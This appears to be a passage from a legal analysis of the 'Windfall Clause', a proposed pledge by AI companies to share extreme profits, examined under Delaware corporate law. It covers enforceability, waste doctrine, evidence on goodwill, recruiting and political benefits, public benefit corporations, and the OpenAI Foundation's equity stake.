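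A late challenger would also face the three-year limit on such claims, which under *Kahn v. Seaboard* runs from the signing of a contract, not from each payment. In *Tyson*, the company disclosed Peterson's contract in December 2001, and the stockholders sued in February 2005, about two months too late to challenge it. The court still let them challenge some stock options from 1999 and 2001, because the directors had allegedly concealed what made those grants improper. A signatory that wants the protection of the time limit should therefore publish its Clause promptly.

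The time limit and the rule against hindsight together leave a stockholder with no good time to sue, which a judge might find troubling. In the Court of Chancery, the three-year period is a strong guideline, not an absolute bar. "Unusual circumstances" can justify an exception, and it would be unusual for a company to earn several percent of the world's output.

If a judge did hear the case, the stockholder would probably seek an injunction, a court order forbidding the payment. She would have to win on the merits, show harm that money could not repair, and persuade the court that fairness favored the order. Losing a known sum does not normally count as irreparable harm, although one Delaware decision suggests that a threatened breach of fiduciary duty is enough.

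O'Keefe and colleagues rely mainly on fairness to the distributor. In the 2012 *El Paso* case, stockholders challenged El Paso's merger with Kinder Morgan, another energy company. They asked the judge to let El Paso seek a better offer, in violation of the merger agreement, while keeping Kinder Morgan bound to complete the purchase if none appeared. The judge thought the stockholders would probably prove a breach of duty, but he refused their request because Kinder Morgan had never agreed to such a bargain.

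In *Revlon*, a counterexample, the cosmetics company's board tried to defeat a hostile takeover by promising a friendly bidder valuable assets and a cancellation fee. The Court of Chancery blocked both, despite the bidder's contract. It regarded the friendly bidder as a participant in the scheme to shut out its rival. A distributor that knew the directors were breaching their duties, or had helped them, could lose its protection in the same way.

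The authors are more confident than these cases justify that a court "will not enjoin" payment under a binding Clause. Kinder Morgan was buying a company, and Delaware judges have shown particular concern for buyers who acted in good faith. A distributor that had paid nothing would have a weaker claim to sympathy. The Tesla ruling would not help it much either, since a court could cancel an unpaid promise without denying anyone compensation for their work. A distributor would be safer if the contract gave it real duties, such as setting up charitable programs, and it had begun spending money on them before anyone sued.

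## What the company gets in return

Directors must be able to explain what the company stood to gain from the Clause. A low cost alone does not make the Clause lawful, because even a small payment is a gift if it has no corporate purpose.

A benefit can be direct, when the distributor promises something in exchange, or indirect, when customers, employees or governments treat the company better because it signed.

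### What the distributor could promise

O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that the contract could require the distributor to publicize the company's philanthropy and set up charitable programs, so that each side would owe the other something, as in an ordinary contract. They think American courts would enforce the Clause even without such promises. Under the doctrine of promissory estoppel, courts can enforce a promise that others could be expected to rely on, and they have long favored pledges to charity. California and New York require proof that someone did rely on the pledge. A distributor could supply that proof by setting itself up to receive the money.

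John Bridge, then a law student, examined the Clause under English law and advised against an agreement in which the distributor gives nothing in return. An English court will not order a company to perform such a promise, so the distributor could claim only damages, and a judge who thought a windfall was "remote speculation" might award very little. A company close to a windfall might then find it cheaper to break the contract than to keep it.

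Bridge's advice concerns enforcement, and an enforceable promise may still be waste. Contract law rarely considers whether a bargain is fair, so a token dollar can be enough, but Delaware's definition of waste requires the consideration to be substantial. Publicity has some commercial value, but probably far less than the $1.08 billion that the Clause costs in the corrected version of the 2019 example. Charitable programs mostly benefit other people. The legal defense therefore depends largely on indirect benefits, and O'Keefe and colleagues propose three.

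### Public goodwill

Customers may prefer a company that has promised to share its gains. O'Keefe and colleagues cite reviews by Marc Orlitzky and others, which found that companies with better social records tend to have better financial results. But profitable companies can also afford to be more generous, so the relationship may run in both directions and does not show how much a company gains by giving.

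They also cite the more skeptical political scientist David Vogel, who thinks social responsibility pays mainly for companies that have built their brand on it and for well-known companies that activists might target. The makers of popular chatbots plausibly belong in the second group. Consistent with Vogel's view, Servaes and Tamayo found in 2013 that social responsibility was associated with higher company value only where customers were likely to know about it. Columbia Business School mentions a 2015 study in which 66% of consumers said they would pay more for products from responsible companies, though people do not always shop the way they say they will.

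None of this research concerns a promise like the Clause, which might produce no visible good works for decades. Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund is a closer comparison. Rao (2026) noted in *Anthropic pledges at least 5% of shares to public-benefit fund* that the company announced the fund amid increasingly negative public reactions to AI. But no one appears to have measured whether the announcement improved the company's reputation.

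### Recruiting and keeping staff

AI researchers are scarce and expensive, and some care about how their employer uses its technology. O'Keefe and colleagues cite employee protests at Google and Microsoft, and report that firms with a strong reputation for social responsibility pay 38% lower wages than firms with a poor one.

The 38% figure comes from Norway. *Is corporate social responsibility associated with lower wages?* (Nyborg and Zhang, 2011) combined official pay records for about 109,000 full-time employees with surveys of students and young professionals. Respondents chose up to five companies they would most like to work for and ticked the qualities they associated with each. A company's score was the share of those choosing it who ticked social responsibility. The 38% is the difference between a company scoring 1, where everyone who chose it ticked the box, and a company scoring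 0, where no one did.

No company scored 1, and the highest score was 0.88. The figure also slightly misstates the regression result. Nyborg and Zhang used the logarithm of wages, so their coefficient of -0.38 implies wages about 32% lower. It shrinks to -0.24 when they compare companies in the same industry, and to -0.18 when they also account for other aspects of a company's reputation. Even these smaller estimates are for men. The last coefficient is only about -0.06 for women, and IZA World of Labor's *Do responsible employers attract responsible employees?* also describes the effect as almost entirely limited to men. A man who moved from an average company to one with a reputation one standard deviation better would earn about 3% less.

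Nyborg and Zhang found an association between pay and corporate responsibility, but they could not rule out that responsible companies differ in the jobs they offer. They found no clear relationship when they used only the survey of young professionals, who had studied subjects such as engineering, IT and business and reported their own pay. That group resembles AI researchers more closely than the full sample does.

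Experiments give better evidence of cause and effect. In *Toward an Understanding of Corporate Social Responsibility*, Hedblom, Hickman and List created a real company and advertised jobs to more than 1,100 job seekers, telling some of them about its social mission. Mentioning the mission attracted 25% more applicants, about as many as a 36% raise would have, and the people it attracted worked more productively. Vanessa Burbano's research, which Columbia Business School summarizes, found that workers ask for less pay from companies that advertise their social responsibility, and that the best performers give up the most pay. But List and Momeni found in another field experiment that such messages can backfire, because some workers who felt they were already doing good shirked their duties.

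The workers in these experiments did short tasks for modest pay. There is less evidence about AI researchers. SignalFire, a venture capital firm, reported in 2025 that engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as to move the other way. Anthropic's emphasis on safety may explain some of that, but so may its growth prospects, its management or the work itself. No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to separate these causes, or to test whether researchers would value a promise about distant profits. Many researchers also own shares in their employer, so the Clause would give away part of their potential gains.

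Suppose a signatory spends $5 billion a year on pay. If the Clause has an expected cost of $1.08 billion, or about $108 million a year, the company would recover that cost by lowering its wage bill by a little over 2%, which is conceivable. At the $20.7 billion cost of a windfall that might be only ten years away, it would need to save about 41% of its wage bill, and recruiting alone could not justify the Clause.

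### Lower political risk

A company that earned several percent of the world's output would be an obvious target for new taxes, regulation or nationalization. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that governments would treat a signatory more gently, partly because citizens who expected a share of the windfall would want the company to succeed. They think the Clause would be especially useful abroad. A foreign government would have less reason to seize a company's local operations if its people were due a share, and other countries that stood to lose from the seizure would object.

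Much of the literature that *The Windfall Clause* cites concerns mining and other extractive companies, which try to avoid protests by funding projects for nearby communities. Those communities can disrupt a mine, and they receive the benefits while it operates. The Clause would pay people who may have no influence over the company's regulators, and it would pay them only if a windfall arrived.

O'Keefe and colleagues also describe the case of Union Minière, which made huge profits from uranium in the Belgian Congo during the development of the atomic bomb. Fearing criticism and nationalization, the company offered the colonial government money for social welfare in 1946, worth between $22 million and $109 million in 2015 dollars. The governor refused because he did not want to draw attention to the profits. About twenty years later, the independent Congolese government nationalized the company's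 operations.

AI companies seem to believe that giving up shares can win political support. *OpenAI could reportedly give 5% stake to US government* (Deutscher, 2026) described one such proposal in July 2026. OpenAI wanted the Trump administration's backing, according to *OpenAI пропонує передати адміністрації Трампа 5% акцій* (UNN, 2026), a Ukrainian news agency's summary of Financial Times reporting. The proposal shows that directors might reasonably expect a political return from giving up equity. It gives less support to the Clause, whose beneficiaries would mostly live outside the United States.

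Signing could even increase the company's political risk. O'Keefe and colleagues discuss Haydn Belfield's objection that politicians may take a signature as a claim that the company will become a giant, and may scrutinize it more closely. They reply that signing suggests the opposite, but concede that the public may still draw that inference.

### Would anyone value a remote promise?

O'Keefe and colleagues defend the Clause as cheap but also call it a "convincing, costly signal" of a company's good intentions. Employees and voters may give a company little credit for a promise that will probably never cost it anything, since a company that privately thought a windfall impossible could sign expecting to pay nothing.

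Their first reply is that people may value protection against an unlikely event, as they do when they buy insurance. Someone who fears losing her job to AI might worry less if she knew she would share in the profits. That is reasonable, but she would have to know about the Clause and expect the distributor to reach her.

Proponents of the Windfall Clause argue that a company gains goodwill as soon as it signs, while the payments are decades away. Discounting therefore favors signing even if the benefits and costs are equal in size. This is correct, but it does not show that the benefits are large.

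Finally, they suggest that a government would probably tax or seize much of a windfall anyway, so the Clause might only take money the company would have lost. But a private contract cannot stop a government from taxing, so a signatory could end up paying both. They therefore tentatively recommend letting a suitable tax replace the obligation.

The goodwill also depends on whether people believe the promise, and O'Keefe and colleagues call this "a challenging bar to meet". Experience with looser commitments supports their caution. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, reported experts' view that Anthropic's governance gives it wide leeway in how it measures its benefit to society. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told her the real test would come when the public benefit became costly. Ortutay also recalled Google's motto "Don't Be Evil", which appeared in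 its 2004 investor prospectus but did not bind the company.

A binding Clause would be more believable than a motto, but Bridge's concern about breach also applies here, because well-informed employees will not value a promise the company could break at little cost. Stronger enforcement therefore makes the Clause more valuable to the company, as well as more expensive.

### What a court would ask

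A judge applying the business judgment rule would decide only whether the directors could rationally expect the Clause to help the company, not whether it had raised sales or lowered wages. O'Keefe and colleagues quote the law professor Jill Fisch, who writes that spending can be lawful even if its benefit is "intangible, noneconomic, or uncertain."

The Delaware Court of Chancery has accepted very general benefits as justification for a corporate gift. In *Theodora*, the case about the camp for underprivileged boys, Vice Chancellor Marvel reasoned that gifts to people in need help justify large private fortunes and so benefit wealthy stockholders in the long run. This resembles the argument that sharing a windfall would protect a company from political attack. But such a general justification may not be enough for a promise that costs far more than the gift to the camp.

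A board could therefore defend the Clause despite the weaknesses in the wage evidence. It could cite the field experiments, survey its own recruits and record why it expected the Clause to help. The board would be unwise to rely on the 38% figure, since a stockholder's lawyer could show that the directors had not checked its source.

### Whose benefit counts

Directors of an ordinary Delaware corporation may help outsiders only for a reason connected to the corporation's own value. The clearest warning is the Court of Chancery's 2010 decision in *eBay v. Newmark*. Craig Newmark and Jim Buckmaster controlled the classified-advertising company craigslist and ran it largely as a community service. eBay owned just over 28% of the shares. To keep eBay from ever changing the company's culture, the two men adopted a "poison pill", a plan that would dilute any stockholder who acquired too many shares.

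The court struck the plan down. It held that directors who choose a for-profit corporation must promote its value for the stockholders' benefit, and could not defend the plan by citing a policy of openly declining to do so. The court applied a stricter standard than the business judgment rule because the plan was a defense against a stockholder's influence. It added that under the business judgment rule it would not question a rational judgment that charitable gifts or better pay ultimately help stockholders. That rule would protect a board that signed the Clause to attract researchers. If the board recorded in its minutes that humanity deserved the money more than the stockholders did, it would invite the objection that defeated craigslist.

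A signatory's board could count social stability as a benefit only to the extent that the signatory itself gained from it. This limit matters because most large investors own shares in hundreds of companies, so they might gain from a Clause that kept the whole economy stable even if the signatory lost by it. In *James McRitchie v. Mark Zuckerberg, et al*, Laster (2024) held that directors owe duties to stockholders as investors in that particular company. The ruling dismissed a suit by James McRitchie, a Meta stockholder, who argued that Meta's directors owed duties to stockholders as diversified investors and had breached them by pursuing Meta's profits at society's expense.

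Laster noted that a company can write different duties into its charter. An ordinary corporation could therefore authorize a Clause openly in its charter, with its stockholders' approval, instead of defending it afterward as good business.

*Simeone v. Disney* (2023) is more encouraging for signatories. Disney at first stayed silent about a Florida law that restricted classroom teaching on sexual orientation and gender identity. After employees complained, its board met and the company publicly opposed the law. Florida then moved to end Disney's control of the special district around its theme park. A stockholder demanded internal records to investigate whether the directors had breached their duties. The Court of Chancery found no credible sign of wrongdoing and refused the demand, since directors may weigh employees' concerns when deciding what is good for the company. The decision supports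 the recruiting argument for the Clause, although Disney had made a public statement, not a gift. The case also shows that a position that pleases employees can anger a government.

### How a public benefit corporation differs

Directors of a public benefit corporation have more freedom, because they balance stockholders' returns against the public benefit named in its charter. Helping outsiders is part of the corporation's purpose, so the directors do not have to present every gift as a way to make money.

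Under section 365(b) of Delaware's corporation statute, directors making these balancing decisions satisfy their fiduciary duties if the decision is informed and disinterested, and is not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". The wording closely resembles the test for waste, but under section 365(b) a sensible person could approve a gift for the good it would do, even if the corporation received little in return.

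Stockholders' financial interests still count, so a board could not give away everything. Stockholders can sue to enforce the balancing requirement, and at a listed company they need to hold only $2 million worth of shares between them. A judge who saw waste as separate from fiduciary duty might still consider a waste claim, although a gift that advances the benefit named in the charter plainly has a corporate purpose.

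Both leading candidates to sign, Anthropic and OpenAI, have this form, and Ortutay notes that the other publicly traded candidates are much smaller. Anthropic's explanation of its fund fits the legal distinction. The company keeps safety research and nonprofit discounts in-house because they have commercial as well as public value. The fund might make large donations or pay specific populations directly, which an ordinary corporation would find harder to justify.

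Anthropic's directors would still have to be disinterested. A trust elects three of the seven directors and nominates a fourth, and the trust's single share carries no right to profits. The founders hold a majority of the votes for the other three seats, and Ortutay reports that they are expected to control the committee that must approve the trust's nominee. A Clause that sent money to the founders' own foundations could therefore lose the statute's protection.

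### The OpenAI Foundation's shares

OpenAI's 2025 restructuring produced something close to a share-based Clause. The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation kept control of the business and received a stake that Pritchard's *Who Owns ChatGPT?* (2026) puts at 26%. It also received a warrant for additional shares if the share price rises more than tenfold after fifteen years. At the end of 2025, the Foundation held about $140.2 billion in equity and $26.8 billion in rights to shares, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). If those rights are mainly the warrant, this remote claim on a leading AI company is already worth far more than the $649 million that O'Keefe and colleagues estimated for the Clause.

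The warrant has a much lower threshold than the Clause. OpenAI was worth about $500 billion when it restructured, so a tenfold rise would value it at roughly $5 trillion. At 25 times earnings, its profits would be $200 billion a year. The Clause's 20% band would start at annual profits of more than $1 trillion.

O'Keefe and colleagues also recommend that a distributor hold nonvoting shares, partly because a transfer of control could expose the deal to stricter review by the courts. The Foundation, however, controls OpenAI. To get its stake, it gave up its earlier right to profits above the caps on investors' returns, so OpenAI can defend the shares and the warrant as part of an exchange. A company signing a purely donative Clause would not have that argument.

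Owning shares does not require the Foundation to distribute their value on any schedule. In 2025 it made about $41 million in grants, roughly 0.02% of the year-end value of its holdings.
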